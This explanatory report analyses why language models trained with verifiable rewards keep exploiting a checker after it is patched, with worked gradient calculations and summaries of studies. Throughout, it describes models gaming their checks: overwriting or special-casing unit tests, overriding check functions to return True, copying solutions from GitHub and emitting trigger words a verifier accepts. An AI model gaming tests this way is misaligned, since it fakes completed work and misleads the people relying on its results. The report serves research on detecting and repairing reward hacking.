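# Exploration and entropy collapse after reinforcement learning converges on an exploit

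## Training against a checker, and what patching an exploit changes

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a language model with a program, the verifier, that checks each response and assigns its reward. For code, the verifier usually runs unit tests, which check whether a function returns what it should. For mathematics, it compares the final answer with a known one. A verifier checks only what it was programmed to check, so some responses pass without doing the task. This behaviour is called an exploit, or a reward hack in many papers.

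Suppose a coding model can write to the file that holds its own tests. Early in training, a few of its responses replace the tests with code that always passes, which earns them full reward. Training reinforces this behavior until nearly every response overwrites the tests. The developers notice, make the file read-only and continue training the same model. The model might keep trying to overwrite the tests, even though doing so now gains nothing and a correct program would still earn full reward.

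Researchers can easily make reinforcement learning converge on an exploit. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models on LeetCode programming problems and gave them write access to the test function, run_tests(). Code that compiled earned 0.5, and code that passed every test earned 3 more. Both models came to replace the test function's assertions with print statements, which cannot fail. Wu and Tang designed the set-up to make the exploit easy to observe, and they grant that restricting a model's permissions on the tests is generally simpler than their own remedy, which works on the model's internal representations. Restricting permissions is sound advice before a run begins, but it may not be enough for a model that already overwrites the tests in almost every response.

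### One training step

A training step begins with a prompt, here a programming problem. The model writes several complete responses to it, called rollouts. The rollouts differ because the model draws each token (a word or a piece of one) at random from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The verifier scores every rollout, and the training algorithm uses the scores to update the model's weights.

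Wu and Tang use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for this purpose, which judges each rollout against the others for the same prompt. The result of that comparison is the rollout's advantage:

*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − *r̄*) / *σ*

*rᵢ* is the reward of rollout *i*, *r̄* is the mean reward of its group and *σ* is the group's standard deviation. Some versions don't divide by *σ*. The update makes tokens more likely in rollouts with a positive advantage and less likely in rollouts with a negative one. Every token in a rollout normally gets the same advantage, so the line that overwrites the tests gets the same credit as the harmless import statement above it. GRPO also clips the update, so a token stops contributing once its probability has moved too far in the direction its advantage pushes it.

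In an example group of four rollouts scored with Wu and Tang's rewards, one contains a correct program, one overwrites the tests and contains no working program, and two contain genuine attempts that fail. All four compile.

| Rollout | Reward, tests writable | Advantage | Reward, tests read-only | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 3.5 | +1 | 3.5 | +1.73 |
| Overwritten tests | 3.5 | +1 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
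| Wrong program | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.58 |
| Wrong program | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

While the tests are writable, the exploit and the correct program earn the same reward. *SimHack* (2026) uses a similar LeetCode environment, where the reward formula gives a response 3 points if it passes either the true tests or the check that the loophole exposes. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) makes the general point that training reinforces any behaviour that satisfies the reward, just as it would a real solution.

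The right-hand columns show a repair working as the developers hope. The correct program stands out more than it did before, and overwriting now scores below the group's mean. The repair works in this group because one of the four rollouts was correct.

### Policy entropy

Whether a group contains such a rollout depends on how varied the model's responses still are. The policy is the model's rule for choosing its next token, and policy entropy measures how evenly that rule spreads probability across the possible tokens. The entropy of a single choice is the sum of each option's probability times the negative of that probability's logarithm.

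Suppose the next token can be one of two, one that starts a rewrite of the tests and one that starts a real solution. If each has a 50% probability, the entropy is 0.69 (using natural logarithms). At 90% and 10% it is 0.33, and at 99% and 1% it is 0.06. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures entropy for a whole model by averaging this quantity over the token positions of sampled responses.

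Rewarding a response raises its probability and lowers that of the alternatives. The responses sampled and rewarded most often during training are those that were already likely, so these updates tend to concentrate the distribution further. However, Hao and colleagues show that rewarding a rare token spreads the distribution out.

Entropy collapse is a fall in entropy so large that rollouts become nearly alike and exploration stops. According to Hao and colleagues, the model then stops finding new solutions, and GRPO's advantages distinguish less between rollouts because the rollouts are nearly identical. Entropy also falls for other reasons, so a run that loses entropy has not necessarily learned an exploit.

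Average entropy does not directly show whether a model is stuck on an exploit. A model could vary its comments and variable names between rollouts, which would keep its token-level entropy fairly high, and still overwrite the tests every time. The exploit rate, the share of rollouts that use the exploit, is a separate measurement, and it depends on the prompt as well as the model. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), the model must build an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number, and it can cheat by overriding the checking function in the test file so that it always returns True. In one experiment, the training prompt disclosed this loophole, and two Qwen models exploited it at rates near 100%. When the researchers removed the disclosure at test time, the exploit almost disappeared, even though the loophole was still open. A model can apparently exploit at close to the maximum rate under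 one prompt and retain other behaviour that a different prompt brings out.

### Two kinds of patch

From here on, "patch" means a change to the reward or the environment that stops the exploit from earning reward.

A reward patch changes the reward an exploit receives but leaves the exploit possible, and it requires a way to recognize the exploit. In the training described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a second model inspected code that had passed the tests, and submissions it judged to be successful hacks received zero reward. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a more resource-intensive verifier on some of the passing responses and examines what reward a caught exploit should receive. This choice matters in GRPO because advantages depend on reward differences within a group. Suppose a group consists of exploits and ordinary failures, and the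 verifier catches every exploit. Giving the exploits the same reward as the failures makes all the advantages zero. Setting their reward as far below a failure's as a pass's reward is above it reverses the signs of the original advantages.

An environment patch, such as making tests read-only, makes the exploit fail. *Maco-RL* (2026) isolated and restored the protected test files so that a model's edits could not affect its score. It also deleted the version history and leftover build files from which models had been copying solutions. Beam used this kind of patch alongside the judge, grading each submission in a separate environment that changes to the model's own workspace could not reach.

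With read-only tests, a response that attempts the overwrite is rewarded only for the rest of its code, which usually fails. Developers do not need to detect the attempt, but they also have no separate penalty for it. A reward patch can add that penalty, though its detector may miss exploits or punish honest work. Unlike a model that writes its whole response at once, an agent that acts over several turns can respond to a "permission denied" message by turning to the actual task within the same rollout.

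Many apparent patches leave another exploit open. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gave models coding tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so models could pass only by cheating. Making the tests read-only stopped models from modifying them, which helped most with models such as Claude Opus 4.1 that relied on this method. Models could still special-case the tests by writing code that recognizes a test input and returns the expected value. The study evaluated finished models and did not train them after restricting access to the tests, so it does not show how an exploit fades or persists under further training.

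*Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that its developers merged 305 fixes across 114 environment repositories during a single training run, some for exploits and others for crashes and broken tasks. In one set of coding tasks, they removed later version history because agents could recover the official solution from it. An audit after that fix found that 24 of 66 sessions instead fetched the repository or the solution from GitHub. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest. In another environment, agents had to build a C compiler, which was re-graded on altered copies of the test programs to catch tables of memorized answers. The alterations changed only names and spacing, so one agent built a table that ignored those changes and matched all 518 altered programs.

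*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) reports something similar from simulated rule-making, where the researchers kept adding patches over 100 iterations. Later outputs often kept the old exploit but looked more compliant with the new wording, because many of the patches addressed the visible expression of the reward and left the mechanism unchanged. In all of these cases, cheating still earned reward, so the model's continued cheating is expected and is little evidence of entropy collapse. If anything, the switch to GitHub suggests that the agents were still sampling alternatives. The puzzle in the opening example arises only when the patch is sound.

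### Learning only from what the model samples

GRPO is on-policy, or nearly so, meaning that it learns from rollouts the current model or a very recent version of it has just produced. A change to the verifier therefore affects training only when it causes a rollout to earn a different reward from the others in its group. In the opening example, where the test file is read-only, a correct program earns a reward of 3.5, but this has no effect on the weights unless the model writes a correct program.

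The effect of a patch therefore depends on the correct-response probability, *q*, which is the probability that the current model samples a response the patched verifier would reward. Before training on the exploit, *q* may have been modest but sufficient. If the exploit has since crowded out honest attempts, *q* may be so low that most groups contain no correct program. When every rollout in a group tries to overwrite the read-only tests and earns the same 0.5, all the advantages are zero, so the group does not train the model towards the task or away from the exploit. The model keeps trying to overwrite the tests because none of its samples earn more. The old reward affects the model only through the probabilities that training left behind.

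*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an episode at OpenAI that shows how narrow a policy can become. A team over-trained a GPT model against a learned score for positive sentiment, and the model came to steer its stories towards wedding parties. The people who described this behaviour tried only prompts taken from fiction, and the model did it with every one. The score came from a neural network, so this was not RLVR, and the team did not patch the score and continue training. If they had started to penalize weddings at that point, the model would have produced few other endings to compare with them.

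Dharna and colleagues collected 26 such anecdotes from across machine learning, and in most of those about unwanted behaviour the researchers fixed the problem and reran the experiment. One team trained a controller for the magnetic coils of a fusion reactor and found that it stabilized the plasma with coils meant for another purpose, which put mechanical strain on the machine. The team removed those coils from the controller's available actions and retrained it. Rerunning from the beginning avoids a low *q*, since the new policy has never concentrated on the exploit. It also discards everything else the first run learned, which is a lot if that run was long and covered many environments.

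### Remedies and the evidence for them

A KL penalty can limit how far a model narrows during training. This term in the training objective penalizes the model for diverging from a reference model, often the one from which reinforcement learning started. Not every run includes it; Hao and colleagues leave it out, citing earlier work in which removing it improved performance and broadened exploration. A model that has narrowed might recover if training resumes from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the model's weights, sometimes with the optimizer's internal state.

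Developers have three kinds of remedy. They can correct the reward so that the exploit earns less, provided that responses within a group still receive different rewards after the correction. They can preserve or restore exploration, through entropy bonuses, KL penalties or methods that raise the entropy of a collapsed policy, in the hope that correct responses appear often enough to earn reward. Or they can return to a checkpoint from before the exploit became dominant and resume training with the patch in place.

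No published experiment seems to test these remedies on the full sequence, in which a run converges almost completely on an exploit, researchers apply a sound patch, and they then measure recovery against the entropy that remained. Existing experiments each cover part of it. Wu and Tang follow an exploit as it takes over, but the tests stay writable throughout. Li and colleagues change the reward of a model that has learned to cheat, but their LeetCode runs start from a checkpoint at which 24.2% of the training rollouts were exploits, which leaves far more variety than a converged run would. Hao and colleagues measure entropy collapse in ordinary mathematics and coding runs. Any account of recovery after full convergence has to combine results like these by inference, and the least certain part is the value of *q* at the moment of the patch.

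## A worked example: how much gradient is left after the patch

A model small enough to solve by hand can show how a low probability of correct responses affects learning. The model has one prompt and two possible responses. The policy samples a correct program with probability *q* and the exploit with probability 1 − *q*. The escape times and group percentages that follow are this report's own calculations from the model. No published experiment measured them, and a real run would not match them exactly.

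### Two possible responses

The policy holds one adjustable number, a logit, for each response. Call the correct program's logit *c* and the exploit's *x*. The softmax function, which language models also use to choose tokens, turns the logits into probabilities:

*q* = exp(*c*) / (exp(*c*) + exp(*x*))

Before the patch, both responses earn 1. The expected reward is 1 at every value of *q*, so training has no reason to prefer either response. After the patch the correct program still earns 1 and the exploit earns 0, which makes the expected reward equal to *q*. Its gradient, the rate at which expected reward changes as each logit rises, is:

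∂*q*/∂*c* = *q*(1 − *q*)  and  ∂*q*/∂*x* = −*q*(1 − *q*)

Training therefore pushes the correct program's logit up and the exploit's logit down by the same amount. This push is 0.25 at *q* = 0.5, about 0.01 at *q* = 0.01, and about 0.0001 at *q* = 0.0001. The patch is flawless and the reward for a correct program is the same in all three cases. The push shrinks because the policy produces correct programs less often.

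The time to escape follows from these gradients. With learning rate *η*, each update widens the gap between the logits by 2*ηq*(1 − *q*), and *q* itself rises by *q*(1 − *q*) for each unit of widening. It is convenient to measure time *t* in units of 1/*η*, so that one unit is ten updates at a learning rate of 0.1. Then:

d*q*/d*t* = 2*q*²(1 − *q*)² ≈ 2*q*² while *q* is small

Starting from *q*₀, the approximate solution is 1/*q* = 1/*q*₀ − 2*t*. The right-hand side reaches zero at *t* = 1/(2*q*₀), which is roughly when the correct program takes over. This takes about 50 units of time for *q*₀ = 0.01 and 5,000 for *q*₀ = 0.0001. Solving the full equation up to the point where *q* reaches one half gives 54 and 5,009.

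For most of this time, *q* stays small. It takes half the time to double and nine tenths of the time to grow tenfold. A developer who patched a run at *q*₀ = 0.0001 and watched it for 4,500 units would still find 999 exploits in every 1,000 responses, so the run would look stuck even though it was close to recovering.

A penalty shortens the escape time by a fixed factor. If the exploit earns −1 after the patch, the difference in reward between the two responses is 2, so the gradient doubles and the escape time halves, but the escape time is still proportional to 1/*q*₀.

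### Groups of sixteen

The expected gradient averages over everything the policy might write, but GRPO estimates it from a few samples. In a group of *G* rollouts, the probability that all of them earn the same reward is *q*^*G* + (1 − *q*)^*G*. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives this formula for any reward with two values, and its main experiments use groups of 16. With *G* = 16 and *q* = 0.001, only 1.6% of groups contain a correct program. The other 98.4% contain only exploits, so every advantage in them is zero.

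No penalty changes that. If the developers set the exploit's reward to −100, the mean of an all-exploit group is also −100, and each rollout still matches the mean exactly. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, the penalty has no effect in the remaining 1.6% either, because the larger difference in reward produces a proportionally larger standard deviation and the two cancel. (A penalty has more to act on when groups mix exploits with ordinary failures, which this example leaves out.)

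Dividing by the standard deviation does amplify a rare success. Suppose one rollout in 16 earns 1 and the rest earn 0. The mean is 1/16. The appendix to *SPPO* (2026) writes GRPO's standard deviation in its unbiased sample form, which divides the squared deviations by *G* − 1 and comes to exactly 1/4 here. The success gets an advantage of:

(15/16) / (1/4) = (*G* − 1)/√*G* = 3.75

Each exploit gets −0.25. The other common convention divides by *G*, as in the earlier table of four rollouts, and gives √15, or 3.87.

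While successes are rare, nearly every group that contains a correct program contains only one. The average update per group is then about 3.75*q*, compared with *q* for the plain gradient. The escape time therefore falls from 1/(2*q*₀) to about 1/(7.5*q*₀).

| *q*₀ | Groups of 16 with a correct program | Escape time, plain gradient | Escape time, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 14.9% | 50 | 13 |
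| 0.001 | 1.6% | 500 | 133 |
| 0.0001 | 0.16% | 5,000 | 1,333 |

The GRPO figure in the first row is slightly optimistic, because groups with two or more correct programs soon become common and each success then counts for less. The approximation is close in the lower rows. A hundredfold fall in *q*₀ still makes the escape take about a hundred times as long.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) reaches a more favourable theoretical result by computing GRPO's advantages from the policy's true success probability, *q*. A success then has an advantage of √((1 − *q*)/*q*), which is 100 at *q* = 0.0001. If every success had this advantage, the escape time would be roughly 1/√*q*₀, or 100 units instead of 1,333. But estimating a success probability of 1 in 10,000 takes a group of well over 10,000 rollouts. In a group of 16, the lowest nonzero success rate is 1/16, so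 the advantage of a single success is at most 3.75.

Larger groups are more likely to contain a correct program but take more compute to generate. At *q* = 0.001, a group of 64 has a 6.2% chance of containing one and takes four times as many rollouts as a group of 16. Skipping groups whose rollouts all receive the same reward saves the compute for updating on them, but Mahrooghi and colleagues point out that those rollouts must still be generated. With 64 groups of 16 per update and *q* = 0.0001, the model would produce a correct program in about one update out of ten.

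### The same obstacle in larger models

The vanishing gradient does not depend on there being only two responses. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, prove a version that applies to any prompt and any reward between −1 and 1. Let *V* be the model's expected reward on a prompt and SD the standard deviation of the reward across its responses. Then:

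‖∇*V*‖ ≤ 6 · *L* · *γ* · SD^(2/3)

*L* is the length of the response in tokens. *γ* measures how strongly a small change in the model's weights can change its next-token logits, at the position where the effect is largest. If the rewards barely vary, the gradient is close to zero, no matter how low the expected reward is.

The proof splits the responses into two sets. Those whose reward is more than a distance *k* from the mean have a total probability of at most SD²/*k*², by Chebyshev's inequality, so they contribute at most 4*Lγ*·SD²/*k*² to the gradient. The rest have nearly equal rewards, so their contributions almost cancel, leaving at most 2*Lγk*. Choosing *k* = SD^(2/3) makes the two parts add up to the bound.

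The theorem's upper bound on the gradient is often loose. In the two-response example with *q* = 0.0001, SD is 0.01 and SD^(2/3) is 0.046, while the actual gradient on each logit is 0.0001.

The theorem depends on how much the reward varies, and responses can differ greatly in their text while earning the same reward. Razin and colleagues note that earlier work showed that the gradient vanishes for nearly deterministic policies, a case they consider unlikely in language models. A model that overwrites read-only tests in hundreds of different ways is far from deterministic, but its gradient still vanishes if none of those responses passes.

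They also observe that the problem can arise "when attempting to reverse an existing behavior of the model", because the model may give non-negligible probability only to outputs with roughly the same poor reward. A patched exploit fits that description, and their controlled experiments closely resemble one. They first trained small image and text classifiers to spread their probability over several arbitrary labels for each example, then changed the task so that one label earned 1 and all others earned −1. For some examples the newly rewarded label was not among the earlier ones, so nearly all of the classifier's guesses earned −1.

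Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, though it had no difficulty where the rewarded label was already familiar. The researchers computed the gradients exactly in these tests, so unlucky sampling cannot explain the failure. A GRPO run has both a small expected gradient and very few samples to estimate it from.

The same pattern appeared in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, with the older models GPT-2 and T5-base. Three of the datasets contained many prompts with low, nearly constant rewards. On two of these, NarrativeQA and ToTTo, reinforcement learning tended to change a prompt's average reward more when its rewards varied more at the start, with correlations of 0.48 and 0.46. Under supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given answers, the correlations were only 0.05 and 0.16.

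Supervised training avoids the problem because it does not need the model to sample a good answer. In the two-response example, training on a supplied correct program gives *c* a gradient of 1 − *q*, which is nearly 1 when *q* is small. Escape from *q*₀ = 0.0001 then takes about 5 units instead of 5,000. Razin and colleagues prove a similar gap for a linear classifier, where the time needed grows at least in proportion to 1/SD² for reinforcement learning and at most in proportion to ln(1/SD) for supervised training.

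In the NarrativeQA experiments, reinforcement learning alone reached an average training reward of 0.101, and higher learning rates, higher sampling temperatures and an entropy term did not improve it. Reinforcement learning after a full supervised phase reached 0.537. Cutting the supervised phase to 40% of its steps and 1% of its labelled examples preserved 96% of that final reward.

For a patched coding run, this suggests training briefly on a small set of correct programs before resuming reinforcement learning. The evidence is indirect, since the GRUE models started from ordinary pretraining and had never learned an exploit. In the example above, a supervised phase that raised *q* from 0.0001 to 0.01 would make the remaining escape 100 times shorter. However, nobody seems to have measured how much a few correct programs raise *q* in a model that has converged on cheating.

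### Slow escape with more than two options

Theorists have studied slow escape most closely in bandits, which are problems with a fixed set of options and a single choice. Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, prove that for any learning rate up to 1 there are starting policies that cannot leave a suboptimal corner before time:

*t*₀ = *C* / (*Δ* · *p*₀)

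A corner is a policy that puts nearly all its probability on one option. *p*₀ is the initial probability of the best option, *Δ* is its lead in reward over the second best, and *C* is a constant. With two responses and rewards of 1 and 0, *Δ* is 1 and the formula has the same 1/*q*₀ dependence as the derivation above. In their simulations, the escape time also rose in inverse proportion to *p*₀ as *p*₀ became small.

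In one set of 20 simulated runs with six options and random starting policies, some runs found the best option quickly and others took many orders of magnitude longer. In a separate simulation in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020), a badly initialized policy spent about 8 million iterations near a suboptimal corner. Mei and colleagues report that two obvious fixes, raising the learning rate and rescaling the gradient to a standard size, did not work well even in simple bandits.

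With a third option, the policy can also move in the wrong direction. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (Mei and Osband, 2026) simulates three options with rewards of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 1%, 5% and 94%. The standard gradient needs more than 7,000 iterations to escape. The second-best option starts five times as likely as the best, so its probability grows first, and then only a 0.1 difference in reward moves the policy toward the best option. A patched model could take a similar detour through programs that pass most of the tests.

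Options worse than the dominant one can also give it a positive advantage by lowering the mean reward. This might happen after a patch under Wu and Tang's reward scheme, where an attempted overwrite still earns 0.5 for compiling, a correct program earns 3.5, and code that does not compile earns 0. If responses that fail to compile outnumber correct programs by more than six to one, the mean falls below 0.5. On average, training would then keep reinforcing the overwrite even though it no longer passes.

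Mei and Osband address this with a modified update that suppresses the influence of rare, harmful options. They prove a bound on the escape time that is logarithmic in the ratio between the dominant option's probability and the best option's, but the bound also divides by the total probability of everything except the dominant option. In the two-response example that total is *q*₀, so the bound still grows at least as fast as 1/*q*₀. The method escapes no faster than the plain gradient in this example because there is no worse option to suppress.

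An older experiment on simulated control tasks comes closest to changing the rules after a policy has settled. Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2021), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, trained a policy to drive a car out of a valley and swapped the left and right actions halfway through. With the settings that had worked best before the swap, the policy trained with the standard gradient did not recover afterwards, and an entropy bonus did not seem to help. On a second task, swinging up a two-link arm, the standard gradient trailed the alternate estimator by less.

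Their own estimator did recover on the driving task. It relied on an estimate of future reward that became too optimistic after the swap, which pushed the policy towards trying other actions. In bandits it could also use random noise in the rewards, and without that noise no method they tested escaped a concentrated starting policy. Unit tests usually give the same program the same score each time, so a coding run would have little noise for it to use.

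### Rare behaviour can still grow

The gradient after a patch is small but not zero, and training can amplify something very rare. Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training models, tested this in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). It asked Llama 3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly added reward whenever one particular word appeared. Each run lasted 100 steps with a batch size of 128.

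| Hidden word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

"Tuesday" had reached 47.7% by step 100 and was still rising. Prime Intellect concludes that amplification is possible from any starting frequency above zero. This is a warning about exploits, but the same process could also bring back a correct response.

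The times also grow more slowly than 1/*q*₀ predicts over part of the range. "Copper" started five times rarer than "midnight" but took only two and a half times as long. Between "copper" and "tuesday", the frequency halved and the time more than doubled, which is at least as steep as the two-response example. The rarest frequencies are uncertain, however. All six percentages match whole-number counts out of 640, so "tuesday" may have appeared in just one story before training.

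A related experiment supports the shape of the gradient. With "silver" as the hidden word, the hidden reward varied most within groups when 34% to 58% of responses contained the word, which is where *q*(1 − *q*) peaks. The variance was near zero before that, and it returned to zero once nearly every response contained the word.

The rare behaviour was easier to reinforce in these experiments than it would be after an exploit is patched. Any forest story can mention Tuesday, but a correct program has to be right throughout. Earlier training also hadn't made the word rarer, and its initial frequency of 0.16% was comparatively high. If the batch size counts stories, "tuesday" would appear about once every five steps at first. If only 0.01% of responses were correct, the model would produce a correct one about once every 78 steps, and a 100-step run might include only one.

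### What the two-response example leaves out

In a real response of many tokens, a low *q* can arise in different ways. Suppose a correct program requires four separate choices, and the model makes each with a probability of 10%. Then *q* is again 0.0001, but a success now reinforces all four choices at once. The same calculation gives an escape time of about 1,700 units, a third of the figure for a single choice. Long responses can therefore recover faster than the simple formula suggests, although the model still has to sample the first success.

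The example also treats *q* as given, but *q* depends on how long the model trained on the exploit before the patch. Let *a* be the probability that the model makes an honest attempt and *s* the probability that an attempt succeeds, so that *q* = *as*. Before the patch, the exploit always earns a reward of 1 and an attempt earns *s* on average, so training reduces *a*. The decline slows as *a* shrinks, because rarer attempts contribute less gradient. After *T* units of training on the exploit, *a* is about 1/(2(1 − *s*)*T*).

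After the patch, the escape takes about 1/(2*sa*) units, or *T*(1 − *s*)/*s*. If half of honest attempts succeed, recovery takes about as long as the run had already spent on the exploit. If one in ten succeeds, it takes about nine times as long. This favors patching early and checking how well the model solves the task when it tries. The same vanishing gradient that delays recovery also keeps honest attempts from disappearing quickly, which is mildly reassuring. The calculation holds *s* fixed, but a model that rarely attempts the task gets little practice at it, so its ability may improve slowly or decline.

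Most language-model training uses Adam, which divides each update by the size of recent gradients, so one success after a long run of zeros can have an unusually large effect. But the model has to sample that success first, and when other prompts still supply ordinary gradients, Adam does not give the stuck prompts larger updates. Razin and colleagues used Adam in the experiments described above, and the prompts with nearly constant rewards still fell behind.

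The most important omission may be that a training run uses the same weights for many prompts. The correct-response probability may be 0.0001 on a hard problem and 0.1 on an easy one. At 0.1, about 81% of groups of 16 contain both correct programs and exploits, and training on the easy problem alone would escape the exploit in a few units of time. If the model thereby learns to leave the tests alone in general, *q* rises on the hard problem even without a success there.

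Choosing prompts that are likely to produce varied rewards can speed up ordinary training. Mahrooghi and colleagues trained a small second model to predict which mathematics problems would do this and gave those to the main model first. On a large set of problems, this method reached standard GRPO's final accuracy in 28% to 64% fewer steps across five models. None of those runs involved an exploit, but after a patch, the same method would favour problems the model could still sometimes solve honestly.

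Shared weights can also hinder recovery. Mei and Osband construct a case in which two situations call for conflicting changes to the same parameters, and their improved update stops at a suboptimal policy. In tests with a small neural network on handwritten digits, however, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the standard gradient. In a coding run, other prompts may have an exploit that the patch missed. Each successful exploit would strengthen the habit of attacking the tests, and those prompts would supply far more gradient than the rare correct program on a patched prompt.

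## Planted verifier errors: what a converged run has kept and lost

How quickly a model can leave a patched exploit depends on *q*, the probability that it still samples a correct response. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted known errors in a verifier, trained models that came to exploit many of them, and measured how often the final models still answered correctly. They did not then patch the verifier, so their results show the state a model would be in when a patch arrived, and any claim about the patch's effect is an inference.

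### The task and the planted errors

In each problem, the model adds and subtracts three to six decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The right answer is easy to compute, so the researchers could train a model on a flawed verifier's rewards and track its true accuracy separately. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Each run lasted 500 steps, with 64 new problems per step and four rollouts per problem. Both models began at roughly 20% accuracy and reached about 90% when trained with a perfect verifier.

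A false positive is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a false negative is a correct answer that it rejects. Some verifiers made these errors at random, with a fixed probability of 20% or 50%. Others followed a rule. One accepted wrong answers whose relative error was below a threshold, and another accepted any response that contained a particular word. A third rejected correct answers that used a common LaTeX marker for displayed formulas, and a second version of it rejected correct answers that lacked the marker.

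The researchers then gave each trained model 500 new problems and sampled 16 responses to each. The table shows the percentage of responses that were correct and the percentage of problems that the model solved at least once in 16 tries.

| Verifier used in training | Qwen, one try | Qwen, 16 tries | OLMo, one try | OLMo, 16 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 86.2 | 16.2 | 75.8 |
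| Perfect | 85.6 | 91.0 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Random false positives, 20% | 84.0 | 89.6 | 89.7 | 93.6 |
| Random false positives, 50% | 82.2 | 89.2 | 87.4 | 92.8 |
| Random false negatives, 20% | 85.3 | 90.4 | 89.2 | 93.4 |
| Random false negatives, 50% | 84.1 | 89.4 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Rejects answers with the formula marker | 85.2 | 88.8 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| Rejects answers without the marker | 85.1 | 90.2 | 84.6 | 90.0 |
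| Accepts relative error below 0.1 | 69.2 | 87.4 | 54.3 | 70.4 |
| Accepts relative error below 1 | 66.9 | 86.4 | 50.8 | 68.2 |
| Accepts anything with "Certainly" | 64.3 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Accepts anything with "python" | 0.6 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 21.2 |

### Why random errors only delay learning

A verifier that passed half of all wrong answers at random cost Qwen only 3.4 points of final accuracy and OLMo 6.1. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, explain this with a quantity called Youden's index, *J*. It is the share of correct responses that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong responses that it accepts. In their model of GRPO, a correct response's expected advantage exceeds a wrong one's by:

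*J* / *σ*

*σ* is the standard deviation of the reward. Random false positives at 50% give a *J* of 0.5, so the gap between correct and incorrect responses shrinks but keeps its sign. No kind of wrong answer is more likely to pass than another, so correct answers remain the best way to earn reward. Learning is slower but moves toward the same result as it would without the false positives.

When a verifier's errors follow a rule, the model can learn the rule. Rules that rejected correct answers for their formatting did little harm, because the models stopped writing whatever triggered the rejection and then learned the arithmetic as usual. False positives reward the wrong answers that trigger them, so those answers become more common during training and the false-positive rate (the share of wrong answers that pass) rises.

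Accuracy fell almost to zero, which *J* alone does not predict. In Rad and colleagues' model, accuracy falls only when *J* is negative, and here *J* cannot fall below zero because the verifier with the "python" rule accepts every correct answer. Their two-outcome model gives every wrong response the same chance of passing, but this verifier passes every wrong response that contains "python" and no others. At the start of training, writing "python" earned reward every time, while an honest attempt earned it about one time in five.

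The rule must also be easy to exploit. When the verifier accepted any response within a certain length range, the models mostly did not learn to produce responses of that length. The false-positive rate usually stayed below 30%, and the error only delayed learning, much as random noise does.

### Near misses, "Certainly" and "python"

With a threshold of 1, the near-miss verifier accepts any answer between zero and twice the true value, so 150 would pass for the example above, whose answer is 79.637. The false-positive rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50. After that, almost every rollout in every group earned full reward, and the advantages were close to zero. Accuracy reached what Egashira and colleagues call a plateau, well below the level achieved with a perfect verifier.

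A threshold ten times stricter raised final accuracy by only two to four points. The shape of the accepted range mattered more. The models were less accurate when the researchers kept only the half of the range above the true answer, or only the half below it, even though the verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start. They suggest that a one-sided range pushes the model to systematically overestimate or underestimate.

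Training with the "Certainly" verifier also led to a plateau. The model learned to open with "Certainly!" and then worked through the sum, mostly correctly. Since the word guaranteed the reward, training no longer favored better or worse arithmetic.

"Python" produced a collapse. The model replaced its usual solution with Python-like code, followed by a block of supposed output containing an arbitrary number. These answers were nearly always wrong. In the example that the researchers print, the model answers −33.054 instead of 79.637.

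The plateaus and the collapse appeared again with three random seeds, two other training algorithms and a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. But an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never discovered the exploit and learned almost as it would have with a perfect verifier.

### Conditional advantage

To predict which triggers cause a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define a trigger's conditional advantage. They take every response that contains the trigger *w*, compute the advantage that a perfect verifier would have given it, and average:

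CA(*w*) = (1/|*S*|) · Σ *A\**(*y*), summed over the responses *y* in *S*

*S* is the set of responses that contain *w*, and *A\** is the true advantage. When one of four responses in a group is correct, as in the earlier coding example, the true advantage is +1.73 for the correct response and −0.58 for each of the others. A word's conditional advantage is 0.58 if it appears in the correct response and one wrong response, and −0.58 if it appears only in wrong responses.

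The researchers sampled 10,240 responses from the untrained model and picked out three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained OLMo on one phrase at a time, for up to 300 steps, with a verifier that accepted anything containing it. Four of these runs show the pattern:

| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
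| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

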